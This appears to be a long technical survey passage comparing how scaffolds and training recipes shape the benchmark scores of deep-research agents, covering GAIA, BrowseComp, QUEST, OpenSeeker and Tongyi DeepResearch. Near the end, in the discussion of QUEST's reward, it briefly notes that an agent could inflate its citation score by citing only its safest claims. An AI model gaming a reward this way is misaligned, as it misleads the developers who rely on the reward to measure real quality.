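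Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They argue that on long tasks, the software around the model (the harness, or scaffold) often affects the result more than the choice between models of similar strength. They would treat leaderboard comparisons that don't describe this software as incomplete and possibly misleading. On SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard scaffold, but Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead.

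Most of Zhang and colleagues' evidence comes from coding, so it may not carry over fully to web research. If it does, it also weakens OpenAI's argument, because a better scaffold would then be a large part of what a rebuilder needs.

The evidence is less clear on whether these effects change which system ranks first. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 configurations in which the ranking of models reversed between scaffolds. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which scores became harder to predict but the ranking stayed stable. If rankings usually hold, public scores can still show which system is ahead, even when they are a poor guide to the size of its lead.

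An early exchange on the forum LessWrong, in the thread *OpenAI releases deep research agent*, shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a fair test. OpenAI had compared its tool's score of 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam with 9.1% for o1. One commenter objected that the tool could browse and the other models could not, which might explain most of the difference. Another replied that OpenAI had trained the tool to use such aids, so a test without them would be misleading.

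In Wang and colleagues' paper, web access raised xAI's Grok 4 from 25.4% to 38.6% on the same exam. That gain of about 13 points gives a rough idea of the size of the effect, compared with the 17.5 points between OpenAI's tool and o1. The models differ, so this doesn't measure how much browsing helped OpenAI's tool, but it makes the first commenter's suspicion plausible. The distinction matters when asking whether OpenAI's training was special, though someone choosing a product can reasonably ignore it.

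### What a success or a failure implies

If a rebuild matches a closed tool's score and the score is sound, then a team can reach that score using what the rebuilders have published. The larger QUEST model from Xie and colleagues, which has 35 billion parameters and a published training recipe, scored 48.2 on DeepResearch Bench, against 47.0 for OpenAI's tool. This result makes it hard to argue that reports of this standard, as the benchmark's judge measures it, require OpenAI's private data.

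However, the published methods include closed models. The team used Claude to write tasks and GPT models for several other jobs, so the result does not show that open components are enough.

The score also depends on the settings. On BrowseComp, the same QUEST model scored 45.5% when it handled a full context window with its own memory system and 64.6% when it used discard-all. OpenAI's tool scored 51.5%, so the rebuild was 6 points behind with the first setting and 13 points ahead with the second.

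An open rebuild that matches a closed system's score doesn't show that the two work the same way. OPPO's scaffold, for instance, used models that others had trained, and its single-attempt score on GAIA was within a point of OpenAI's. Anyone who inferred OpenAI's design from OPPO's code would have missed the training that Fulford and Tobin considered most important.

A match also doesn't show what the closed system can do beyond the test. Xie and colleagues also trained a QUEST model with only 2 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, using imitation without reinforcement learning. It matched or beat OpenAI's tool on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, although it was tested only on text questions and on just a sample of the exam. It scored far below the larger models on the two report-writing benchmarks, so its GAIA result alone would have given the false impression that it had reproduced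 deep research.

We learn much less from a failed rebuild, because the rebuilders may have missed a step. If Hugging Face had tried only JSON actions, which lowered its agent's score by 22 points, the agent would have finished well below Magentic-One. Hugging Face might then have wrongly concluded, because of one choice of format, that a scaffold could not come close to OpenAI's tool.

Even more can go wrong in training. Xie and colleagues describe two ways of grading reports that did not work. In the first, a judge model marked each criterion as unmet, partly met or fully met, and about half of the reports got nearly full marks. In the second, the judge compared each report with one from a stronger model, and QUEST's report almost always lost. Neither method gave the model much to learn from. The team then had the judge score both reports from 0 to 10 on each criterion, which worked. A group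 that ran out of money after the second attempt could have honestly reported that the method failed.

A small calculation shows how weak the evidence from one failure is. Let R be the claim that the published means are sufficient, and let q be the chance that a competent team succeeds if R is true. If R is false, no team succeeds. After n independent failures,

odds of R after = odds of R before × (1 − q)ⁿ.

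If q is 0.2 and R starts at 50%, one failure lowers R only to 44%. Ten failures would lower it to about 10%. In practice, ten failures would lower R by less, because open teams often start from the same base models and copy each other's recipes, so they are likely to miss the same step. Teams also rarely publish failed attempts, so nobody knows n.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions.

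1. Does the capability come mainly from the scaffold or from the model? Hugging Face's original argument needs the scaffold to do most of the work, and OpenAI's needs the model to. Zhang and colleagues propose a test that could prove them wrong: run several comparable models in several scaffolds, and see whether changing the model moves the scores more.

2. Can independent teams repeat the training? Yu Su's claim depends on it. A trained rebuild is strong evidence that they can, but less so if its makers needed a closed model to write the tasks, demonstrate the searches or grade the answers. In that case open teams might always depend on the companies they are trying to catch.

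3. Do equal scores mean equal ability? Leaked answers and different test conditions can make two systems look closer than they are, or further apart. Even a clean score on short factual questions may say little about long reports, as the smallest QUEST model shows.

4. How long is the lag? Cloutier and colleagues think it is shrinking with each generation, while Mollick's estimate is longer than the optimists'. Part of the difference may lie in what people count as catching up, since an open system can reach a closed one's old benchmark score well before it does the same work equally well.

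## How much of a score comes from the scaffold

To find out how much of a closed tool's lead comes from its scaffold, one would run the tool's model and an open model, each in both the tool's scaffold and an open one, and compare the four scores.

| | Closed scaffold | Open scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Closed tool's model | The product as sold, which outsiders can test | Missing |
| Open model | Missing | The rebuild, which outsiders can test |

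Outsiders can test the two complete systems, but they can't swap the models between scaffolds. The closed tool's developer offers its model only as a complete agent that does its own searching, and hasn't published the scaffold's code.

Let y(m, s) be the score of model m in scaffold s, with C for closed and O for open. The gap between the two systems splits as

y(C, C) − y(O, O) = [y(C, C) − y(C, O)] + [y(C, O) − y(O, O)].

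The first bracket is what the closed scaffold adds for the closed model, and the second is what the closed model adds in the open scaffold. Both contain y(C, O), the closed model's score in the open scaffold, which outsiders can't measure. The gap can also be split using y(O, C), the open model's score in the closed scaffold, but that score is missing too. The two splits agree only if the closed scaffold adds as many points for the open model as for the closed one.

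OpenAI's tool scored 67% on GAIA, and Hugging Face's rebuild scored 55% with o1 in place of the open model. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of that 12-point gap comes from OpenAI's scaffold. If OpenAI's research model had scored 60% in Hugging Face's scaffold, OpenAI's scaffold would account for 7 of the points. If it had scored 66%, the scaffold would account for only 1.

General-purpose closed models are a partial substitute, since anyone can pay to run GPT-5 in an open scaffold. But they lack the research training that OpenAI gave the version of o3 in its deep-research tool, and that training may account for much of the gap between the tools.

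Programming offers a rough parallel to the closed scaffold, because companies let customers run their coding agents directly. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. Neither model completed longer tasks there than in METR's own default scaffolds, one of which is a plain ReAct loop. On SWE-bench Pro, however, Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points from Claude Code, so a company's own scaffold seems to help on some tests and not others.

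### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

The most direct evidence on GAIA comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, which Jason Starace published in June 2026. Starace pre-registered the study, recording the predictions and design before collecting any data. One scaffold it tested was a standard ReAct loop. In another, planner-actor-rater, the same model lists the next steps, carries them out, and either accepts the answer or sends the work back with a reason. In the last, planner-then-executor, the model writes a full plan without using any tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt.

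Five models attempted the 139 public questions on Levels 1 and 2 three times in each scaffold. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. These Level 2 results exclude runs that a software fault ended.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 points |
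| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points |

The scaffold mattered a great deal for Opus and very little for GPT-5.5, whose Level 1 scores differed by only 4 points between scaffolds. Each of the three strongest models came first in a different scaffold, though their leads of 4 to 7 points could be chance.

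Starace had predicted a gap of at least 10 points for at least one model on Level 1, and Haiku's was 23 to 25. The prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold failed. On Level 1 the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but on Level 2 it was large for all three and largest for Opus. Perhaps a poor scaffold wastes more of a model's ability on hard tasks. Or perhaps Opus was already near its ceiling on Level 1, so no scaffold could make much difference there. Starace's data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Model strength alone can't explain the gaps, because GPT-5.5 is also a leading model and its gap was small on both levels.

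A statistical test confirmed that scaffolds affect models differently. Starace fitted one regression that gave each scaffold the same effect on every model and another that let the effect vary by model. The second fitted far better (χ² = 83 with 8 degrees of freedom, p < 0.0001). This is a problem for the two-by-two table, because the two ways of splitting a gap will often disagree.

Opus's 28-point gap probably overstates the effect of how a scaffold organises the work. The ReAct scaffold gave the model a browser to steer from page to page, while the other two had a search tool that used the model provider's own search where possible. Between those two, which had identical tools, Opus's scores differed by about 1 point, so most of its gap may come from the web tools. Sonnet's and GPT-5.5's scores each differed by about 4 points between the same two scaffolds. Gemini scored 11 points higher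 with planner-then-executor, and Haiku scored 26 points lower.

The software fault also makes the figure uncertain. Anthropic's service began returning an error code that its own SDK couldn't read, and 314 runs failed, all in the two scaffolds with a planner. Counting these failures as wrong answers reduces Opus's gap on Level 2 to 14 points. But excluding them probably removes harder questions from those scaffolds' scores, because the fault struck runs that had gone on long enough for the software to condense their history. The true gap is likely between 14 and 28 points.

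Starace also switched off the models' reasoning to save money, although the plan had been to leave it on. A model that can reason before it acts may need less help from a separate planning step, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use. GAIA's public answers have also been online for years. A model that has memorized an answer will get it right in any scaffold, which would shrink the gaps and could partly explain why GPT-5.5's scores were steady across scaffolds.

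On Level 2, the ReAct scaffold averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, against 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor, but it was less likely to recover from a tool error. It reached the right answer after an error 38% of the time, compared with 57% for planner-actor-rater and 51% for planner-then-executor. The choice of model and scaffold also affected cost. A correct Level 2 answer cost $0.23 from Gemini with planner-then-executor and $1.20 from Sonnet with planner-actor-rater.

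### A score is a lower bound

If a scaffold can hold a model back, then a measured score is best read as a lower bound on what the model can do. Define a model's ability a(m) as the best score it could reach in any scaffold. Then for whichever scaffold s₀ a team happened to use,

a(m) = max over s of y(m, s) ≥ y(m, s₀).

As Starace notes, METR's researchers treat their own measurements this way. They spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two of their models and gave the others a lighter treatment. (Luck or leaked answers can still push a single score above the bound.)

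*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) suggests how loose the bound can be. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks (82.1%) in each of two scaffolds. But the outcomes differed on 12 tasks, and together the two runs solved 38. Some of that difference is luck, since a second run in the same scaffold would also have solved a few new tasks.

A tool's score is a lower bound on what its model can do, so the difference between two scores doesn't bound the difference between the models. If a closed tool scores 67% and a rebuild scores 55%, the model in either one might do much better in another scaffold, and the real gap could be larger or smaller than 12 points. Such comparisons seem more likely to be unfair to the open model, because a company can tune its scaffold to its own model, while outsiders often test an open model in a scaffold written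 for a different one.

Hugging Face's scaffold may make open models look weaker than they are. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that in Princeton's runs on GAIA, the open model DeepSeek V3 scored 28.5% in Hugging Face's scaffold and 36.4% in Princeton's general-purpose one. DeepSeek R1 went from 24.9% to 30.3%, while GPT-4.1 scored about the same in both, with 50.3% and 49.7%. These were single runs, so part of the difference could be chance.

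### Holding the model fixed

Several 2026 studies do for research agents what Starace did for GAIA. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared three open scaffolds: Alibaba's for Tongyi DeepResearch, OpenResearcher's, and its own, also called CORE (unrelated to CORE-Bench). It ran each scaffold with three models on the fixed document collection of BrowseComp-Plus.

| Model | Tongyi scaffold | OpenResearcher | CORE |
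|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.7% | 91.5% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 80.7% | 87.1% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 65.7% | 79.9% | 80.1% |

Because every scaffold here is open, we can separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, which is impossible for OpenAI's tool. GPT-5.4 in CORE beats Alibaba's model in Alibaba's scaffold by 29.3 points. If we start from the weaker system and change the scaffold first, the score rises by 14.5 points, and changing the model then adds 14.8, so the scaffold accounts for about half of the gap. If we change the model first, it adds 19.0 points and the scaffold only 10.2, or about a third. The scaffold's share therefore depends on the order of the changes, even when all four combinations of model and scaffold have been measured.

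Alibaba's model did worst, by 14 points, in the Tongyi scaffold that Alibaba designed for it. The likely reason is the amount of text. Each search call in that scaffold returned about 15,000 tokens, compared with 1,400 in OpenResearcher, and the model made only 5 search calls per question instead of 21. Vuong and colleagues had replaced live web search with their own index, which may not suit the Tongyi scaffold. But retrieving whole documents, as that scaffold originally does, gave an even lower score of 63.1%.

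To keep results short, CORE searches passages of about 1,000 tokens but shows the model only the most relevant snippet from each. The model can retrieve more of the surrounding text, and the scaffold replaces any snippet it has already shown with a brief reference. Alibaba's model scored 4.6% without any tools, 62.6% with plain passage search, 70.8% when the search returned snippets, and 80.1% with the other two features added.

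In tests run by its own developers, CORE came first in all nine combinations of model and document collection. Its margin over OpenResearcher ranged from 0.2 to 14 points, and the largest was on a collection of 553 million documents with only 57 questions. CORE also used an extra model to re-rank search results, so better search accounts for some of its lead.

For long reports, *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long et al., 2026) reran three open systems on a single model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, and compared them with its own system. With the models their developers had chosen, FS-Researcher led the three on DeepResearch Bench, scoring 53.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. EnterpriseDR with Gemini 2.5 Pro and WebWeaver with a large Qwen model both scored 50.6. On the shared model, FS-Researcher came last with 48.0, behind WebWeaver at 50.8 and EnterpriseDR at 49.2. Much of FS-Researcher's lead evidently came from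 Claude.

VeriTrace scored 52.6 with the same model. It keeps a map of the concepts in a question and what it still needs to find out about each, and revises the map when the evidence contradicts it. The 4.6-point gap between the best and worst scores understates the difference, because this benchmark's formula compresses scores. Without that compression, the judge rated VeriTrace's reports about 20% higher than FS-Researcher's. When Zhao and colleagues removed the main features of their scaffold, its score fell by 2.8 points, to below WebWeaver's. However, they had developed VeriTrace with small models in mind, and FS-Researcher's developers might have written different prompts for Qwen.

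The most striking result for an open scaffold comes from *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 144 research questions. Each question has a hidden list of connections between topics taken from Wikipedia, and a judge model checks which of these connections a report covers. The score combines breadth (how many main directions the report takes up) with depth (how far it follows each one).

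The team ran most open models in a simple scaffold that searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia. On a small set of 24 questions, it also ran one open model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, in LangChain's open scaffold. Its score rose from 45.4 to 57.1. That was higher than OpenAI's o3 Deep Research (52.2) and close to the best system on those questions, Claude Opus 5 with built-in search (58.7).

But LangChain's scaffold also ran 134 searches per question instead of 10, searched the live web, and wrote reports of about 7,100 words instead of 1,400. Longer reports can cover more. When Huang and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Flash for about 1,200 words in the simple scaffold, its score dropped from 43.2 to 38.2, although its reports became only 15% shorter. Longer reports don't always score higher, however. On the full benchmark, Perplexity's reports averaged almost 9,000 words and scored 46.1, while Grok 4.5's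 reports were about 1,700 words and scored 51.0.

Someone choosing a system can reasonably count the extra searching as part of the scaffold's effect, because the scaffold decides how long to search and how much to write. But testing whether LangChain organises the work better would require giving both scaffolds the same budget, which nobody has yet done for this pair.

The same paper comes closer to filling the missing cells by testing one model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, in two set-ups. The model scored 36.5 with Alibaba's built-in search and 47.9 in the simple open scaffold. The open scaffold had an advantage because it searched only Wikipedia, where the hidden lists came from. Even so, the result shows that a provider's own set-up is not always the best one for its model.

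### Whether a gain carries over to another model

A scaffold that adds 12 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash may add nothing for another model, so a published gain could be useless to anyone using a different model. In Starace's study, switching from ReAct to planner-then-executor raised Gemini's Level 2 score by 17 points and lowered Haiku's by 7.

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether improvements to a scaffold carry over from one model to another. It had coding agents rewrite the prompts, tools and code of simple agents that ran on GPT-4.1 mini, then ran the improved agents on other models. The gains carried over well on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, where GPT-4.1 went from 55% to 79% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 59% to 81%.

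On GAIA, which is closer to deep research, the rewritten agent raised the small Qwen3-4B from 8% to 16% but lowered Gemini Flash from 26% to 21%. There were only 87 validation questions, so neither change is clearly more than chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar problem on 15 retail tasks, where the noise in a single run was 13 points, about as large as the differences between scaffolds.

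CORE's nine wins are better evidence that some improvements help models in general. Shorter, more relevant search results would plausibly help almost any model, because every model has a limited context. The benefit of instructions about when to plan or check an answer seems more likely to depend on the model, since some models already do this well without being told. That would fit the opposite results for Gemini and Haiku, but no one has tested the explanation.

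The scaffold's effect on rankings also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistently the same models rank across different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on the hard version of CORE-Bench but only 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of tasks on websites. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether changing the scaffold reverses rankings. The 0.15 figure is very uncertain (the range is almost 0 to 0.58), but it is a reason not to assume that rankings of web agents are stable.

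Zhang and colleagues' test compares how much the model and the scaffold each affect scores. On BrowseComp-Plus, changing the model moved the score by 12 to 19 points, and changing the scaffold moved it by 9 to 14. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a similar pattern in SWE-bench submissions, estimating a range of 48 points across models and 38 across scaffolds. The SWE-bench teams chose their own combinations of model and scaffold, so some of the best scaffolds may have scored well because of extra work by their teams.

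How much the scaffold contributes also depends on which models are compared. When Princeton ran GAIA with Hugging Face's scaffold, scores ranged from 19.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 62.8% for GPT-5, a much wider range than most changes of scaffold produce. The scaffold can easily decide which of two similarly strong models scores higher, but it usually can't make an old or small model match a leading one on the same test. Hugging Face was therefore right that the scaffold matters a lot, but these results don't support its early description of OpenAI's tool as an ordinary model with a better framework.

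### What published prompts and code are worth

A good open scaffold can add 10 points or more to an existing model's score without training. Changing the scaffold's code appears to help more than changing prompts alone. When Ursekar and colleagues let a coding agent change only prompts, tool descriptions and settings, the average score over five benchmarks rose from 50% to 54%. When the agent could change the whole program, the average reached 61%. On GAIA, the score rose from 7% to 11% with the limited changes and to 26% when the agent could change the whole program.

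Running a scaffold costs money even when its code is free. LangChain's scaffold needed a paid search service and hundreds of model calls per report, over 90% of them to summarise web pages. Part of the apparent advantage in design comes from spending more on each question.

A team that adopts someone else's scaffold should first test it with its own model, preferably against a plain ReAct loop. Teams that release scaffolds could help by reporting results for several models and testing the main components separately, as CORE's makers did. Without such tests, it is hard to know what to copy. Zhang and colleagues point out that public scaffolds differ in many ways at once and come from teams with different engineering budgets, so comparing whole scaffolds can't identify which part helped.

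If OpenAI published its scaffold, outsiders could run open models in it and fill one of the missing cells. They might not gain much else. If, as Fulford said, the model drives the whole process, the prompts and code around it could be quite simple, and a rival would still need a model with the same training.

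## How open teams train research agents and what they borrow from closed models

If OpenAI's lead comes mainly from training a model on whole research tasks, as Fulford and Tobin said, then rebuilders need to repeat that training as well as write a good scaffold. In October 2025 Alibaba described an agent trained this way, and in 2026 university groups and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, published agents along with their training data. Training improved these agents a great deal, so the general method works outside OpenAI. It is less clear whether the method works without closed models, because some teams used them to write tasks, summarise pages and grade answers.

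### Learning from a teacher and learning from rewards

Most of these teams start with distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). For a research agent, the teacher attempts a set of questions, and the team fine-tunes the student on the saved trajectories. Training minimises

L = −Σₜ log π(rₜ, aₜ | Hₜ₋₁),

where the thoughts r, actions a and history H come from the teacher's run and π is the student's policy. The loss is low when the student gives a high probability to the teacher's choices. Teams usually keep only the trajectories that end in a correct answer, a filter known as rejection sampling.

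Since OpenAI's tool doesn't show its full trajectories, open teams have used general models or other open agents as teachers.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher's trajectories, but the model has to succeed some of the time. In a common version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model attempts the same task several times and the training compares the attempts with each other. An attempt with reward Rᵢ gets the advantage

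Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, gets two right, and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the right attempts more likely. If all eight attempts fail, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the task. This is why many teams use imitation first and turn to reinforcement learning once the model can solve some of the tasks.

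### What Alibaba published and held back

Alibaba's agent went through more training than most. According to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report*, the team started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a model trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or use tools. The first stage, "mid-training", continued next-word prediction on a large amount of synthetic agent behaviour, such as breaking down a problem or choosing between possible next steps. The team then fine-tuned the model on trajectories from "high-performing open-source models", which the report doesn't name, and used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Finally, it averaged the weights of several variants of the model.

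Software wrote the training questions without human help. It built a graph of linked facts from the web, picked out a part of the graph, turned it into a question and then blurred the details to make the answer harder to look up. One published example begins with an army officer whose report on a mineral discovery led to a commemorative coin. The question follows the officer's unit through a war, a change of name and a move to a new division, then asks which regiment it swapped places with in the 1930s. (The answer is the 12th Cavalry Regiment.)

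During reinforcement learning, the team removed questions that the model always or never solved, and added harder ones as the model improved. The team concluded that good data and a stable training environment mattered more than the algorithm.

Alibaba published its agent's weights, tool code and prompts, along with scripts for repeating the benchmark tests, and described its algorithm in detail. It withheld the training questions and trajectories, which by its own account matter more than the algorithm. An outside team could therefore run the agent or copy the outline of the method, but it would have to make its own training data.

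### Two sets of training data that anyone can download

Two papers from March 2026 tried to fill this gap. Li and colleagues built OpenResearcher from about 6,000 questions in MiroVerse, an existing open dataset. Their teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI had released. It attempted each question 16 times and produced more than 97,000 trajectories, of which the team used about 55,000 with correct answers. The teacher ran its 5.76 million searches on a local collection of documents. The same searches would have cost $5,760 through Serper or $28,800 through SerpAPI, both commercial search services.

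Fine-tuning on these trajectories raised the score of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano from 20.8% to 54.8% on BrowseComp-Plus and from 10.6% to 26.3% on BrowseComp. Its teacher model scored higher on BrowseComp-Plus, at 62.2%, with the same three browsing tools.

In the team's experiments, training a student model only on teacher trajectories with wrong answers worked as well as training it only on correct ones (55.1% against 54.8%). The student was evidently learning how to search, when to open a page and when to stop, and a failed search can demonstrate much of that.

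The documents mattered far more. Li and colleagues used the known answers to find about 10,000 supporting pages on the web and added them to the collection. Without these pages, the trained model scored 6.4%, well below the untrained one. The teacher almost never found a supporting page but still answered 44% of the training questions correctly, presumably from memory or by guessing. A student model that copies such runs may learn that searching does not help it find answers.

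OpenSeeker generated its questions differently. Du and colleagues started from a random web page, followed its links and pulled out the main people, places and things. A language model wrote a question that required following several of the links, then replaced the names with vague descriptions so that a simple search wouldn't find the answer. The team threw out any question that a strong model could answer from memory, and any that it couldn't answer even when given the relevant material.

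The team also made the task easier for the teacher model than for the student model. As the teacher worked, a second model condensed its older search results. The student had to learn the same decisions from the full, messy pages.

OpenSeeker, trained in a single fine-tuning run on 11,700 examples, scored 48.4% on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, against 46.7% for Alibaba's agent. Du and colleagues present this as a win over a much more expensive training process. But the Chinese test has only 289 questions, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −6 to +10 points, and the lead could be due to chance. On the English BrowseComp, OpenSeeker scored 29.5% on a sample of 200 questions and Alibaba's agent scored 43.4% on the full set, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

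OpenSeeker makes a good case that a small, high-quality dataset can be enough. An earlier open agent, MiroThinker, scored 10.6% on BrowseComp after fine-tuning on 147,000 examples. The two agents started from different base models, so the data may not explain the whole difference in their scores.

Both teams released their trajectories, so other teams can train on the 11,700 examples from Du and colleagues. But Du and colleagues call their teacher only "the teacher LLM" and don't say whether it is an open or a closed model.

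### How QUEST makes tasks it can grade

In May 2026, Xie and colleagues published QUEST, which they had trained to write reports and cite sources as well as find facts. To grade this work, they gave each training task a rubric tree, which divides the requirements for a good answer into smaller and smaller checks.

Suppose the task is to find three museums that open on Mondays, with a ticket price and a source for each. The grading tree has the overall score at the top, a branch for each museum, and, at the lowest level, checks for whether the museum opens on Mondays and whether the cited page gives the price. An answer that gets two museums right can earn partial credit, so the model learns more from it than it would from a right-or-wrong grade.

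For tasks with checkable answers, the process starts with popular search terms from Google Trends. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 browses the web for facts about them and arranges the facts into a tree. GPT-5.2 refines the tree and Claude checks it. Claude writes the question only after this check, so that the question fits the grading criteria. GPT-5 turns the tree into a Python program that grades answers. The team kept 5,934 of the 17,000 tasks this produced.

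Open-ended tasks have no answer key. For these tasks, the tree always has DeepResearch Bench's four main headings, with more specific criteria below them. Claude writes a reference report, and a judge model scores the agent's report against it using DeepResearch Bench's formula. QUEST was therefore trained on that benchmark's scoring method, which could explain some of its good result there. The team kept 2,227 of these tasks, bringing the total to 8,161.

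The tasks seem good. Human annotators checked 200 examples from the fine-tuning data and passed at least 96% of them on each criterion. The grading programs matched human judgements in 108 of 110 cases and accepted wrong answers in the other two.

### The three stages of training

QUEST's mid-training teaches the model to condense a long history into a structured summary and to extract the relevant parts of a web page, both of which a long search requires. The two sets of exercises total about 1.36 million examples, all by-products of running agents to make the rest of the data.

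For fine-tuning, the team used Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch as the teacher. The teacher tried each task five times. If it failed a task with a checkable answer, it got three more tries with the grader's comments as a hint. This produced 23,920 trajectories from 7,028 tasks. GPT-5.2 polished the final reports for the open-ended tasks.

The 1,133 remaining tasks went into reinforcement learning. They include 864 that the teacher had never solved, so at this stage the student could learn something that its teacher had not demonstrated. The reward is

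R = 0.75 · s_rubric + 0.25 · s_fact · s_rubric,

where s_rubric measures how well the answer meets the rubric and s_fact is the share of citations that support their claims, leaving out any that the checker couldn't settle.

On an open-ended task, the judge might give the agent's report 0.72 and the reference report 0.78. The agent's share is 0.72 / 1.50, or 0.48. QUEST converts these shares into five levels: 0.5 or more earns the full 1, and anything from 0.475 up to 0.5 earns 0.75. So s_rubric is 0.75. If six out of ten citations hold up, s_fact is 0.6 and

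R = 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.5625 + 0.1125 = 0.675.

Perfect citations would raise the reward to 0.75. A report that fails the rubric completely gets 0 however well it cites, because s_rubric multiplies both terms. The agent therefore can't earn a reward with a well-sourced report that doesn't answer the question. One weakness is that s_fact measures a proportion, so an agent could raise it by citing only its safest claims, and the rubric would have to penalize this.

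| Stage | Training material | Computing | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 1.36 million exercises | 32 H100 chips for about 5 days | Better results overall when it came before fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning | 23,920 trajectories | 32 H100 chips for about 1 day | Higher scores on most fact-finding tests, lower scores for reports |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,133 tasks, eight attempts at a time | 32 H100 chips for 80 training steps | Much higher scores for reports, slightly lower on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam |

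The last two stages each helped in some ways and hurt in others. Fine-tuning lowered the score on BrowseComp-Plus, which allows only one search tool, because the model kept calling the other tools it had learned to use. Xie and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning weakened the model's general reasoning because the training mainly rewarded good research reports.

Results from other agents support the idea that reinforcement learning mostly improves what it rewards. Ai2 trained its first DR Tulu with rubrics for long answers. According to its model card, *DR Tulu 8B*, reinforcement learning added about 11 points on the four long-form benchmarks but only about 3 on three others. WebSailor-V2, another Alibaba agent, specialises in questions with short answers, and reinforcement learning raised its BrowseComp score from 24.4% to 35.3% in the comparison by Du and colleagues.

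The first two stages of training QUEST took about 4,600 GPU-hours. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that is a little over $9,000, which a university group can afford. The full cost was higher because this figure excludes reinforcement learning, fees for closed models and failed experiments. In one of those experiments, training the model on pairs of better and worse reports was unstable and led to overfitting. A mid-training exercise in predicting search results helped on its own but lowered scores when combined with the other mid-training exercises.

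### How much the base model contributes

Xie and colleagues applied their training recipe to two base models from Alibaba. QUEST scored 37.0% on BrowseComp with Qwen3-30B and 45.5% with the newer Qwen3.5-35B, which is only slightly larger. The newer model also gained 12 to 13 points on BrowseComp-Plus, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, though it lost 6 on LiveResearchBench, a test of long reports. Its average over eight benchmarks was 6.4 points higher. An open team can therefore make considerable progress by repeating the same training on a better base model that someone else has released.

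Training still makes a large difference when the starting point is nearly the same. Alibaba's agent, the smaller version of QUEST and OpenSeeker all started from a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. On BrowseComp, Alibaba's agent scored 43.4%, QUEST 37.0% and OpenSeeker 29.5%. This 14-point spread is larger than the 8.5 points QUEST gained from a new base model. The comparison is rough because the agents also used different scaffolds and OpenSeeker's score comes from a sample of the questions.

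Measuring what training adds also requires a reliable score for the untrained model. Xie and colleagues followed Alibaba's description as closely as they could, but consistently got lower scores than it had published for Qwen3.5-35B on BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam. They used these lower scores as their baseline. If Alibaba's undisclosed settings bring out more of the model's ability, some of QUEST's apparent gain from training would disappear in a better scaffold.

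### The closed models inside an open recipe

Xie and colleagues say they "released everything: models, data, and training scripts", and other teams can download all of these. But the paper also lists which model did each job, and closed models did most of them.

| Job | Model |
|---|---|
| Writing tasks, rubric trees and reference reports | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Refining rubrics and polishing the teacher's reports | GPT-5.2 |
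| Writing the grading programs | GPT-5 |
| Summarising web pages and condensing the agent's history | GPT-5-mini |
| Adding citations to the training reports and checking citations | GPT-5-mini |
| Demonstrating searches | Tongyi DeepResearch (open) |
| Judging answers in reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B (open) |

GPT-5-mini wrote the summaries and page extracts that QUEST's model learned to reproduce in mid-training. Most of QUEST's 1.36 million mid-training examples are therefore distilled from an OpenAI model, although they teach reading and summarising rather than searching.

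This limits what we can learn from QUEST about independence from closed models, because the paper includes no version built with open models alone. QUEST also approached OpenAI's original deep research tool partly with the help of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5. Nobody could have followed this recipe when OpenAI launched the tool in February 2025, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't exist yet.

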